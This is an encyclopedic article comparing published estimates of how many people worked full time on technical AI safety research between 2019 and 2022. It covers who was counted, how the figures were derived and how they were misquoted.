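# Estimates of the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers, 2019 to 2022

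## What was being counted, and why the number mattered

Technical AI safety research is machine learning, mathematical or conceptual research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Few people did this work full time between 2019 and 2022, and nobody took a census of them. Estimates came from career advisers, journalists, an annual industry report and individual researchers, and most were between about 50 and 300. These figures are the main record of the field's size before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They also mattered at the time because people choosing careers and funders choosing grants wanted to know how crowded the field was.

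### Technical research, governance and AI ethics

Technical AI safety research is motivated by the worry that a capable system may pursue its goal in a way its designers would never accept. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), Robert Wiblin warned that technical safety problems could, in the worst case, threaten humanity's existence. He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. In one of his examples, a drug company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. The algorithms produce a compound that prevents cancer very well but releases a poison years later, because people who die early do not live long enough to develop the disease. Wiblin uses "technical research" to mean the work in mathematics and AI that would prevent such outcomes. Many sources call it alignment research,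 a somewhat narrower term for the effort to make a system's goals match what people intend.

The work takes several forms. Transparency research tries to let people directly inspect the goals and properties of a system that has learned from data. Robustness research looks for ways to stop noise or hostile inputs from breaking a system. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what someone wants from what that person does. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) lists all of these as relevant to safety and notes that some also make AI systems more capable. A researcher can therefore do useful safety work without describing it that way, which makes it hard to say where the field ends.

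Governance and strategy work deals with questions about people and institutions, such as how governments should regulate AI or how countries might avoid an arms race over it. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran grantmaking on advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, similarly separated misalignment risks from strategic risks. Misalignment risks concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks concern how influential actors will respond to AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute employed both technical and strategic researchers, so anyone counting technical researchers could not sort people by employer alone.

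AI ethics is a separate and much more public field. It covers, among other things, bias in algorithms, fairness and the transparency of automated decisions, mostly in systems already in use. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) found that publications on fairness and transparency at ethics-related conferences had grown fivefold since 2014. The safety estimates mostly leave this literature out because they concern a more extreme kind of harm. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines "AI existential safety" as preventing AI from posing risks whose moral significance is comparable to human extinction or greater. Benjamin Hilton, who produced the later 80,000 Hours figures, used a similar boundary, though not everyone accepts it. His *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people…* (2023) included only time spent on potentially existential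 risks, and left out ethics and safety work that bears on them indirectly.

### Who employed the researchers

Some of the best-known researchers worked at AI companies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, had staff working specifically on safety. So did Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei founded in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI.

The field also included nonprofits. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which began working on the risks of machine intelligence in the early 2000s. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists two more that started in 2021: Redwood Research, and the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Universities also had groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future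 of Humanity Institute.

Finally, some researchers were independent, with no employer in the field, and often lived on grants. One of them, John Wentworth, published much of his work online. Independent researchers' position became easier around 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund shifted its grantmaking towards individuals. The fund is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good and also includes 80,000 Hours. An estimate restricted to AI companies misses all independent researchers, along with every nonprofit and university group.

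### People, full-time researchers and full-time equivalents

Even with an agreed list of employers, the number of researchers depends on how part-time work is counted. In a group of five, two people might work on safety full time, two might give it half their week, and a doctoral student might spend one day in five on it. The headcount is five, the number of full-time researchers is two, and the number of full-time equivalents (FTE) is 3.2 (2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2). Of the three, FTE best measures how much work gets done, but the counter has to know, or guess, how people divide their time.

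A headcount can be much larger than the number of full-time researchers. Leech counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for alignment research. To his knowledge, 37 of them worked on alignment full time, so the headcount was about two and a half times the number of full-timers.

The count also depends on whether it includes support staff. Wiblin estimated that around half the staff of a research organisation do something other than research, such as management, hiring or communications. Hilton estimated that about 400 people were working directly on existential risks from AI at the end of 2022 and another 800 were in complementary roles, though he was very uncertain about the second number. If both figures are right, counting both groups would have tripled the total.

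### Why an extra researcher might be worth more in a small field

80,000 Hours wanted the number because it advises people on which problems to work on, and it treats neglectedness as a reason to choose one. Open Philanthropy first created the method, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes in detail. The aim is to estimate the good that one more person, or one more dollar, would do. Since nobody can measure that directly, the framework breaks it into three factors, which *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the method, sets out as follows:

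- scale: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The size of the field enters the calculation through neglectedness. One new researcher enlarges a field of 100 people by 1%, and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. If the two fields are equal in scale and solvability, the new researcher does a hundred times as much good in the smaller one.

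For example, Wiblin guessed in 2017 that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk by about 1%. By that guess, adding one person to a field of 100, a hundredth of a doubling, would reduce the risk by about 0.01%. Adding one person to a field of 300 would reduce it by about 0.003%. Both reductions are tiny, but the framework's users thought the stakes were large enough for them to matter.

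The step from 100 people to 300 rests on the assumption that each doubling of a field produces about the same amount of progress, however big the field already is. Total progress then grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, N, so the value of one more is proportional to 1/N. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical argument for this. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average. Researchers solve the easy ones first. If about as many problems need 10 to 100 units of work as need 100 to 1,000, the second batch takes ten times as much work as the first and yields the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort then brings the same gain as the last, and the same is true of each doubling.

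The result holds even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which they spread their effort evenly over everything unsolved. Between 200 and 1,000 units of total effort, the value of an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the logarithmic rule would give a fifth. But the approximation is weaker at the beginning and end of a field, and AI safety in 2019 was near its beginning. A very small field may lack the people to train newcomers. Hilton named mentoring as a bottleneck in August 2022, since the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had few senior members. An extra junior researcher could then be worth less than the 1/N rule implies, and an extra senior one much more.

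*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* criticizes the inference more broadly, arguing that diminishing returns do not guarantee that money goes further in a neglected area. This limited point is sound. Diminishing returns mean that the thousandth researcher in a field adds less than the hundredth did, but they don't determine how either compares with a researcher working on another problem. A field can also be small because its problem is hopeless. The framework leaves that to the solvability score, which its designers call the hardest of the three to judge, so a low headcount alone is weak evidence that another researcher would have a large impact.

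According to the framework's own description, a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and a motivated person could exploit this. Anyone who counts only specialists in existential risk must therefore also judge scale and solvability for that same narrow problem. Leech wrote that numbers like these had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. He later came to think they were too low because they omitted relevant research at universities, but he still did not think the correction would change the field's priority.

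His conclusion makes sense because the scoring is coarse. The framework gives a problem 8 points for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full-time, 6 points for 1,000 and 4 points for 10,000, so a tenfold difference in staff changes the score by two points. By interpolation, fields of 50 and 300 people differ by about one and a half points, and revising an estimate from 300 to 400 changes the score by a quarter of a point. Hilton made that revision in December 2022, after about two days' work, and judged that it did not seem to matter much for anyone's decision. People who needed only the order of magnitude had little reason to spend months on a proper survey. Using the same figures to measure growth from one year to the next requires much more precision.

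### The 2017 figure and the estimates that followed

The usual starting point is Wiblin's 2017 statement that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He concluded that, with so few people at work, the easiest and most useful discoveries had yet to be made. The figure is an upper limit, so the actual number could have been 30 or 95. It also does not separate technical researchers from strategists, although the profile it comes from recommends both kinds of work.

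Later estimates were more specific but counted different groups. An article in Vox, a news site, gave about 50 people working full time on technical safety in 2020. The State of AI Report (2021), an annual survey of the industry, counted fewer than 50 full-time researchers at the major AI laboratories. Three sources then gave 300 within three months in 2022. Hilton's estimate, in August, covered everyone working directly on existential risk from AI, including governance researchers and advocates. Stephen McAleese's September estimate, which *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) restates, covered technical research alone and was measured in full-time equivalents. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), published in October, counted safety researchers at large AI labs. The three figures are consistent only if they rest on different definitions of safety research.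 Hilton's implies about 200 technical researchers worldwide, against McAleese's 300, and 300 at the large labs alone would leave almost nobody at nonprofits, at universities or working independently.

| Date | Author | Figure | Work counted | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wiblin | Fewer than 100 | Making AI safe; technical work not separated | Worldwide |
| 2020 | Leech | 37 full-time, of 94 people | Alignment research | Alignment Forum authors |
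| 2020 | Vox | About 50 | Technical, full-time | Worldwide |
| 2021 | State of AI Report | Fewer than 50 | Safety research, full-time | Major AI labs |
| August 2022 | Hilton | About 300, two-thirds of them technical | Technical, governance and advocacy | Worldwide |
| September 2022 | McAleese | About 300 FTE, plus 100 non-technical | Technical, with non-technical listed separately | Worldwide |
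| October 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth | About 300 | Safety research | Large AI labs |
| December 2022 | Hilton | About 400 FTE, three-quarters of them technical | Technical, governance and advocacy | Worldwide |

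## Who counts as a technical AI safety researcher

Stephen McAleese (September 2022) and Benjamin Hilton (January 2023) both published their rules for deciding whom to count. Both estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers, although they counted different people.

McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted anyone doing that work as a researcher, whether their title was research scientist, research engineer or research analyst. Technical research included machine learning and conceptual work. He listed governance, policy and writing about the field itself, such as his own post, separately.

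Hilton also counted only work on existential risk, but he defined it more narrowly. He included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on the problem. He excluded people still building the skills for a safety job, as well as engineers whose AI systems were useful to safety researchers but not designed mainly for them.

| Group | McAleese | Hilton |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness or interpretability researchers not aiming at existential risk | Out | Out |
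| Research engineers on safety projects | In | In |
| Engineers building general AI systems | No written rule | Out |
| Graduate students doing safety research | In | No separate rule |
| People in training programmes | In | Out if still learning |
| Operations and other support staff | Out | Counted separately |

McAleese's treatment of part-time work is a little unclear. He wrote that he counted only people working full time, but also that he counted two half-time researchers as one. He said he wanted to measure research capacity, so he probably meant full-time equivalents.

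### Purpose or subject matter

Suppose two researchers write almost identical papers on making an image classifier less sensitive to noise. One hopes the method will eventually help to control much more capable systems, and the other wants a more reliable medical scanner. McAleese and Hilton would count only the first, but a rule based on subject matter would count both.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses a rule of this second type. An article qualifies if it is mainly about making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects. ETO calls this definition "broad by design". Articles on robustness, explainability, alignment, undesired bias and the monitoring of AI systems normally qualify. CSET staff labelled articles by hand to test and refine the definition, and ETO then trained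 a classifier to apply it to the English-language AI articles in its database.

The field is much larger under this rule. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, an average of 7,500 a year and roughly 2% of all AI research. Converting articles to researchers requires knowing how long each article took, but if the average was even a tenth of one person's working year, the field would have 750 full-time equivalents. At a quarter of a year, it would have nearly 1,900.

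The count also depends on which research subjects are included. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what to aim for instead of having the goal written in. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found a little over 15,000 papers, less than 1% of AI research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) put research on interpretability and understanding models at 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025, so leaving it out would have removed more than half of the safety papers in 2020. The 2020 share may be unreliable, because *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and its percentages for 2020 are consistent with a sample as small as 34.

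Counting by subject could add thousands of machine learning researchers, but it also removes some of the theorists McAleese included. ETO normally excludes research agendas, and articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research are less likely to qualify. Some conceptual alignment research consists of such articles. McAleese's example of conceptual work was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report the information it holds internally.

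The most prominent institutions also differ between the two approaches. In ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. McAleese's 2022 list has three researchers at Carnegie Mellon, all in one laboratory, and no entry for either Chinese institution.

### Engineers and support staff

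Including research engineers doubles the count at some organisations. One reader of McAleese's post pointed out that the Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit founded in 2022, had four research scientists and five research engineers. But the organisation also said it expected everyone on a project to help shape the research, and the same reader thought the line between the two roles at Redwood Research was too blurred to be useful. McAleese and Hilton had good reason to include engineers, since a count based on job titles would mostly have reflected differences in how organisations name jobs.

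Engineers who build the models that safety researchers study are harder to classify. Testing a way of supervising large language models requires a trained model, but counting everyone who helped train one would bring in much of the technical staff at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Hilton's rule excludes these engineers unless safety research is the main purpose of the system they are building. This lowers the total, probably by a lot. The exclusion seems right for a measure of neglectedness because the companies would train most of these models anyway.

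The rule is hard to apply from outside, particularly at Anthropic, which both built models and did safety research. McAleese estimated 15 researchers there, with a range of 5 to 40. It was the only estimate on his technical list in which he had low confidence.

Operations staff, whom Hilton kept separate, could change the total more than any group of engineers. McAleese excluded operations staff in principle, but it is easy to include them by mistake when counting small organisations. AI Impacts, which studies questions about the future of AI, listed two researchers and two support staff on its website, and McAleese counted three people there.

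### Students, interns and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley depends heavily on whether students are included. McAleese first listed 30 researchers there. A reader objected that the Center had two researchers and six research fellows, and that only two or three of the fellows were doing recognisable alignment research. Including the Center's founder, Stuart Russell, the reader put the total at perhaps six.

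McAleese went back to the website and found 40 people: the same eight researchers and fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He regarded the students and interns as full-time researchers. But he doubted that all 40 worked at the Center full time, and he suspected he had already counted some of them elsewhere. He therefore entered an estimate of 25, with a range of 5 to 50.

No simple rule gives 25. Counting only researchers and fellows gives 8, adding the graduate students gives 29, and adding the interns gives 40. The difference between 8 and 40, from one university group, is more than a tenth of McAleese's worldwide total. Hilton's rule would probably exclude most of the interns, but it's unclear how it applies to doctoral students, who are in training and also write many of a university group's papers. A fourth-year student with several safety papers is hardly "skilling up" in Hilton's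 sense, while a student in the first term may be.

The question came up again three years later, when McAleese listed 10 full-time equivalents for the Center in his 2025 count. Someone who worked there called this a major undercount and estimated 18, but warned that not everyone on the website worked on AI safety.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a similar mix. McAleese found two people in its AI safety group, one governance researcher, and nine scholars and affiliates, and listed 10 technical researchers. The reader who had objected to the Berkeley figure thought four was closer. McAleese found one leader and nine research staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and counted all 10.

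Training programmes raise the same problem. SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022, by one reader's recollection, or about a tenth of McAleese's total. McAleese included people in such programmes, while Hilton's rule excludes anyone still learning. To estimate how much research is under way, it is better to count only the fellows who are already producing research, but websites rarely show which ones are.

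### How much of an institute to count

Governance researchers are outside the technical total, but McAleese's list of them is the clearest example of how counting an institute's whole staff as existential risk researchers can inflate an estimate. His first version listed about 93 people. One reader argued for about 42, then added 13 people at two organisations that McAleese had missed, for a total of about 55.

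| Organisation | First entry | Reader's figure | McAleese's later entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | A few | 10 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | 0 | Removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | 0 | Removed |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | A few at most | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | A few at most | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | A few at most | 4 |
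| Epoch, which studies trends in AI | 10 | About 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI, an AI company | 10 | A few at most | Moved to the technical list |

Some of these corrections concern support staff. McAleese removed the Stanford and Berkeley initiatives, which had no full-time researchers of the relevant type. Others concern subject matter. The Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute, listed 21 research fellows, but many also worked elsewhere and only a few seemed to study existential risk. The reader found only about three research staff on the AI page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also in Cambridge, alongside many affiliates, advisers and co-founders.

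McAleese and the reader disagreed about CSET, where the reader had heard that well under 10 people focused on safety. McAleese kept his figure of 10 because he saw a core group of about five researchers, 20 to 30 others, and more than 20 publications that year, though only about half of the publications seemed related to AI governance. His final governance total was 86, which also included people and organisations missing from the first version.

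The Leverhulme Centre reappeared in his 2025 count with 25 full-time equivalents. A researcher there replied that the figure covered a wide range of work on governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerned the most transformative forms of AI. A quarter would be about six full-time equivalents.

McAleese considered his technical figures more reliable than his governance figures because technical research is more clearly defined. That is probably true of specialised groups such as Redwood, but a large computer science department poses the same difficulty as the Leverhulme Centre. He mostly avoided this difficulty by listing individual laboratories.

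### Krueger's objection

In a January 2023 comment on Hilton's estimate, David Krueger argued that emphasising how few people worked "directly" on existential risk was somewhat likely to be counterproductive. McAleese had counted Krueger's research group at Cambridge as seven people.

He objected partly on grounds of accuracy, writing that many researchers outside the count were doing work technically indistinguishable from that of researchers inside it. He added that those inside did not know which research would reduce the risk most, and that what little consensus existed was probably due in part to their community's insularity.

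He also worried that a count like this could encourage an "us-vs-them" attitude or suggest that other AI researchers did not matter, even though more of them were becoming concerned about the risks on their own. He wanted the field to work out which research was especially useful for preventing catastrophe and to build agreement about it with people outside the community.

Hilton used a strict rule mainly because much of the wider work on AI safety and ethics seems somewhat relevant to existential risk, and he saw no easy way to decide how much of it to include. A comment under *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile that carried the estimate, also argues for a strict rule, because a lot of safety work on lesser harms isn't very relevant to existential risk. In biology, by contrast, it says much of the policy work on major pandemics is also relevant to existential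 ones. The comment concludes that nearly everyone in such a count probably belongs to the effective altruism movement, which somewhat supports Krueger's point about insularity.

Hilton asked whether his estimate would be truthful under a range of plausible definitions, and his 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 people accounts for his uncertainty about which definition is right. Still, counting every robustness and interpretability researcher in full could easily bring the total above 1,000.

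Krueger has the better argument on accuracy. A method for making systems robust works equally well whatever its inventor was worried about, so a measure of neglectedness should include it, but only to the extent that it helps with existential risk. If 1,000 outside researchers did work that was on average a tenth as relevant as specialist research, they would add the equivalent of 100 people to a field of 300. Leech tried to make this kind of adjustment for universities. Hilton's rule is easy to apply, but it gives indirect work a weight of zero, which is almost certainly too low. Nobody has good evidence for what the weight should be.

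### Where later counts draw the line

McAleese's 2025 count includes about 600 technical full-time equivalents at some 70 organisations and uses slightly different criteria from his 2022 count. At the large AI companies, he included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He also included several AI security companies. The 2022 list had an "Other" row of 80 independent researchers, students and training programme participants who were not at any listed organisation. The 2025 list has no such row, although it names a few individuals and includes SERI MATS as an organisation.

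The member of the Berkeley center who disputed its entry also argued that the 2025 figure measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, so it misses researchers who focus entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to such an organisation. Likely omissions included Chinese institutes and "responsible AI" programmes at American universities. The figure also includes employees of safety organisations who do other work, but the critic expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed that he was using employment at these organisations as a proxy. He gave the example of someone who identifies as a language model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count would leave that person out.

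80,000 Hours has since moved towards a broader count as well. Its *Loss of control* says that McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100, made up of 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, may be an undercount for the same reason. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also from 80,000 Hours, says that probably around 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control. Its footnote cites the same total of 1,100, so the 1,000 "researchers" include policy staff and advocates.

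## Round figures published between 2019 and 2022, and their sources

Figures for the size of the field often changed meaning as people repeated them. Most of the round figures published between 2019 and 2022 were quick guesses or came from someone else's work. The traceable ones come from a few sources, so two figures that agree may share a source. These sources are the State of AI Report's 2021 count, Leech's work on university research, and AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice started.

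McAleese collected many of these figures in *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022) before making his own count of 277 technical researchers. He gave most of the collected figures a sentence each and rarely explained how they were reached.

### Vox's 50

According to McAleese, Vox reported that about 50 people in the world were working full time on technical AI safety in 2020, but the year is doubtful. McAleese probably meant the Vox article *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of introductory readings on effective altruism, linked to it in November 2020. The article's web address contains the date 21 December 2018, so the figure may describe the field in 2018, unless Vox revised the text later.

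There is no sign that Vox counted anyone, but its figure looks reasonable beside the lists Leech compiled for *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He found 37 full-time researchers on the Alignment Forum, about 39% of its authors. He also noted that a review of 2019 research by a writer called Larks included about 110 AI researchers who had published that year. If 39% of them also worked full time, that would be 43 people. The two lists overlap and neither is complete, so roughly 50 full-time researchers in 2019 or 2020 is believable. That would be a little high for 2018 if Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was right that there were about 30 in 2017.

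### From fewer than 100 to between 100 and 200

McAleese also cited a presentation that put the number of people working full time on technical alignment in 2021 at fewer than 100. This was probably the State of AI Report, a slide deck that gave the same upper limit for alignment researchers that year. If so, McAleese omitted that the report's figure covered only seven organisations, and he listed it among estimates for the whole field.

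Two forum posts from 2022 gave higher numbers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a figure of 100 to 200 full-time technical researchers, and one on the discussion site LessWrong gave about 150. McAleese reported no method for either.

The range of 100 to 200 was also circulating by word of mouth. One person who repeated it online in mid-2022 admitted having no great reference for it, but argued that it was compatible with the State of AI Report's figure because the report had left out independent researchers and smaller organisations, and the field had grown in the months since. These are sensible reasons for a number above 100, but without an estimate of how many people to add for each, they would have supported 120 as well as 200. The 150 on LessWrong is the midpoint of the same range and may have come from the same hearsay, though there is no proof of this.

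### Benjamin Todd's two estimates

Todd published two estimates in 2022, the second three times the first. He made the first in a Twitter thread responding to the idea that AI safety already had all the researchers it could use. It was a Fermi estimate that multiplied two guesses, about ten groups and about ten researchers per group, to get 100 people. He thought the number had grown from about 30 in 2017, and he contrasted it with more than 100,000 researchers working to make AI more capable.

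Todd's guess about the size of a group was good. McAleese's list, made the same year, has 21 named groups with an average of just over nine researchers. Todd had only half as many groups, and his multiplication left out independent researchers. In a comment on McAleese's post, Todd wrote that his thread had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. This is consistent with McAleese's list, which includes six groups that started in 2022.

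The second estimate was 300 technical researchers. It appeared in a footnote to *Introduction to effective altruism* (2022), on a website run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it was online by early August 2022, before McAleese finished his count. The footnote cites two earlier attempts to measure the field:

- Leech had estimated 270 to 830 full-time equivalents. The footnote objected that his idea of alignment research was too broad.
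- AI Watch had produced a list of 160 "notable" researchers who had worked on AI safety. Many of them had not published on the subject for over a year.

The footnote then gives 300 as its final estimate but shows no calculation connecting it to either source. The number is just above the bottom of Leech's range and nearly twice the AI Watch figure, so it looks like a judgement about where the true number probably lay between them. A later version of the footnote kept the estimate at 300 but limited the objection to the upper end of Leech's range, which depended heavily on adding up small fractions of many researchers' time.

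According to the footnote, its numbers are accurate to within a factor of about three, which would put the field between 100 and 900 people, but some interpretations of the question could make them wrong by a factor of ten. Todd also told McAleese that 300 seemed more likely to be too high than too low. The main text of the introduction gives a more cautious figure of "a couple of hundred researchers".

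The AI Watch figure is weak evidence. One reader of McAleese's post asked where the 160 had come from. Another had checked the database a few weeks earlier and found it "very bad", with no entry for John Wentworth or for several mentors in the SERI MATS training programme. As far as that reader could tell, it also lacked entire organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and Conjecture, an alignment company in London. As a count of active researchers, the 160 therefore omits people who should be included, but it also includes people who had stopped publishing, and nobody had measured either error. Leech had taken a raw count of 778 from the same database two years earlier, so the result depends mostly on who qualifies as notable.

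Todd's comparison with the rest of AI research changed even more than his estimate of the safety field. In the thread, researchers making AI more capable outnumbered safety researchers by 1,000 to 1, while in the footnote the ratio was about 130 to 1. For the footnote, he started from 87,000 authors who had posted AI papers to a preprint server in 2020 and roughly halved that to 40,000 people working on new advances. Both ratios support the view that safety was neglected. Todd had only revised his guesses, so the drop of almost 90% within a year is not evidence that the imbalance shrank. The current version of the introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, makes the same comparison with a few thousand alignment researchers on one side and hundreds of thousands, or potentially millions, of people on the other.

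When McAleese's count came out close to 300, Todd remarked that their estimates seemed pretty close. The agreement is some evidence for the figure, because McAleese went through organisations one at a time, while Todd had relied on AI Watch and Leech. But Todd's estimate had a margin of a factor of three, so it would have been compatible with almost any result McAleese could have reached.

### Effective altruists and grant recipients

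McAleese's list also includes an estimate that about 2,000 people were "highly engaged" in effective altruism in 2021, and that 450 of them worked on AI safety. The figure of 450 is the highest estimate he collected.

The figure can't serve as an estimate of technical researchers because it does not separate them from policy and support staff, and it leaves out researchers with no connection to effective altruism. Hilton thought in August 2022 that about two-thirds of the people working on existential risk from AI did technical research. Two-thirds of 450 is 300, the same number that he, Todd and McAleese published in 2022. This is probably a coincidence, because Hilton's fraction applied to people working directly on the problem, and the 450 may include many who supported them.

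McAleese's list has no headcount by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) or the Long-Term Future Fund, although they were the field's main funders and well placed to know how many researchers there were. Todd's 300 is the closest to a funder's figure, because Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the organisation that published it, but the number came from Leech and AI Watch. The funders did publish lists of their grants. These are hard to turn into a count of people, because a grant to a nonprofit may pay for two researchers or ten, and researchers at DeepMind didn't need grants.

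### The State of AI Report's count in 2021

The 2021 *State of AI Report*, by the investors Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, found that fewer than 100 researchers were working on AI alignment at seven leading organisations, which included both companies and university groups. Unlike most people quoting figures, Hogarth and Benaich had gathered their own data.

The count included only long-term alignment research, not safety work on nearer-term problems. Its stated source was "primary research" by the team that produced it, with no explanation of whether this meant reading staff pages, asking employees or something else. DeepMind had the largest and most established alignment team, under its co-founder and chief scientist Shane Legg.

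Relative to headcount, the largest teams were instead at Anthropic (42%) and "HCAI" (36%), which is almost certainly the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Both percentages suggest that Hogarth and Benaich were strict about whom they counted. They left out more than half of the staff at Anthropic, which described itself as an AI safety and research company, and nearly two-thirds of the people at the Berkeley centre, which exists to work on alignment. If the centre had about 40 people, the number McAleese found on its website a year later, 36% would be about 14 researchers, which is between his estimate of 25 and his reader's six.

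The executive summary of the same edition gives a different figure, fewer than 50 researchers working full time on AI safety at "the major AI labs". The obvious explanation is that the summary covers only companies and leaves out the university groups, though it doesn't state this. It also refers to AI safety, which is broader than alignment. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since both are upper limits and any number below 50 is also below 100. But quoting the summary instead of the slide makes the field look half as large.

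Neither number is a worldwide estimate. Hogarth and Benaich listed smaller or newer efforts on a separate slide, including the Alignment Research Center, David Krueger's new group at Cambridge and Redwood Research, which they described as a ten-person organisation. A worldwide total would also include independent researchers. That total could have been somewhat more than 100 or well below 100 in late 2021 and still fit their findings, because they published an upper limit but no lower one.

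This is the round figure most clearly supported by new data, but nobody outside the team could check the team's method.

### How 300 people became 300 researchers at large labs

A year later, Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2022) moved safety from the politics chapter into its own. One slide gives an estimate of 300 full-time AI safety researchers. Hogarth and Benaich had done the previous year's count themselves, but the notes to this slide credit the number to the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which Hilton had written that August.

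Hilton had not estimated 300 researchers, and his figure had nothing to do with large companies in particular. The description changed twice in about two months:

| Where the figure appeared | Who the 300 were | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours profile, August 2022 | People working directly on existential risk from AI, about two-thirds of them technical researchers | Anywhere |
| State of AI slide, October 2022 | Researchers working full time on AI safety | Not specified |
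| State of AI launch text, October 2022 | Safety researchers | Large AI labs |

The slide described a group that included advocates as researchers, which was a modest and common error. Benaich and Hogarth made a much larger one in the launch text, where they wrote that an estimated 300 safety researchers were now working at large AI labs, compared with under 100 in the previous year's report. They repeated the claim in their list of key takeaways.

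The claim about large labs is almost certainly wrong. The previous month, McAleese had estimated that DeepMind had 20 technical safety researchers, OpenAI 20 and Anthropic 15, for a total of 55. Even the upper ends of his ranges for the three companies add up to 150. Other companies employed some safety researchers, but they are unlikely to have employed another 150 or more.

The comparison with the year before is also flawed because the earlier figure of fewer than 100 covered only long-term alignment research at seven organisations, some of them academic. The 2021 figure for "major AI labs" was fewer than 50. If the launch text had used that number, the supposed growth would have been at least sixfold instead of threefold, but the comparison would have been just as meaningless because the 300 included governance researchers and advocates from all over the world.

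The October 2022 figure is therefore Hilton's estimate, described differently. It adds no evidence about the size of the field, and its conflict with Hilton's and McAleese's totals is only apparent.

The slide has better evidence that the field was growing. It lists new nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research, and reports that more than 750 people had taken part in an online introductory course on AI safety. Course participants were not yet researchers, but some would become researchers later.

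To show how small the safety community was, Hogarth and Benaich compared it with the number of authors at three large machine learning conferences. They counted the conference authors for the slide, but not the safety researchers. The notes include a few lines of code that collect authors' names from a conference's online schedule and remove duplicates. The chart is labelled "30x". If that is the ratio of conference authors to safety researchers, it would mean about 9,000 authors for 300 safety researchers. The comparison is between people who had contributed to at least one paper and people who worked on safety full time. Counting both groups by authorship would probably have narrowed the gap, because many people who publish on safety work on it only part time.

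Hogarth continued to argue that the companies were doing too little. In an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, which Longreads summarised, he urged them to invest more in alignment research.

### Safety teams at the AI companies

McAleese's notes cite no figures published by DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic for the size of their safety teams, and he did not attribute any team size to a named employee. He consulted people who worked at some of the organisations on his list, but did not say which ones.

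Even an official number might have needed explaining. Hogarth and Benaich reported in 2022 that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had begun to spend half his time on safety. He would appear in a headcount but not in a list of full-time safety researchers.

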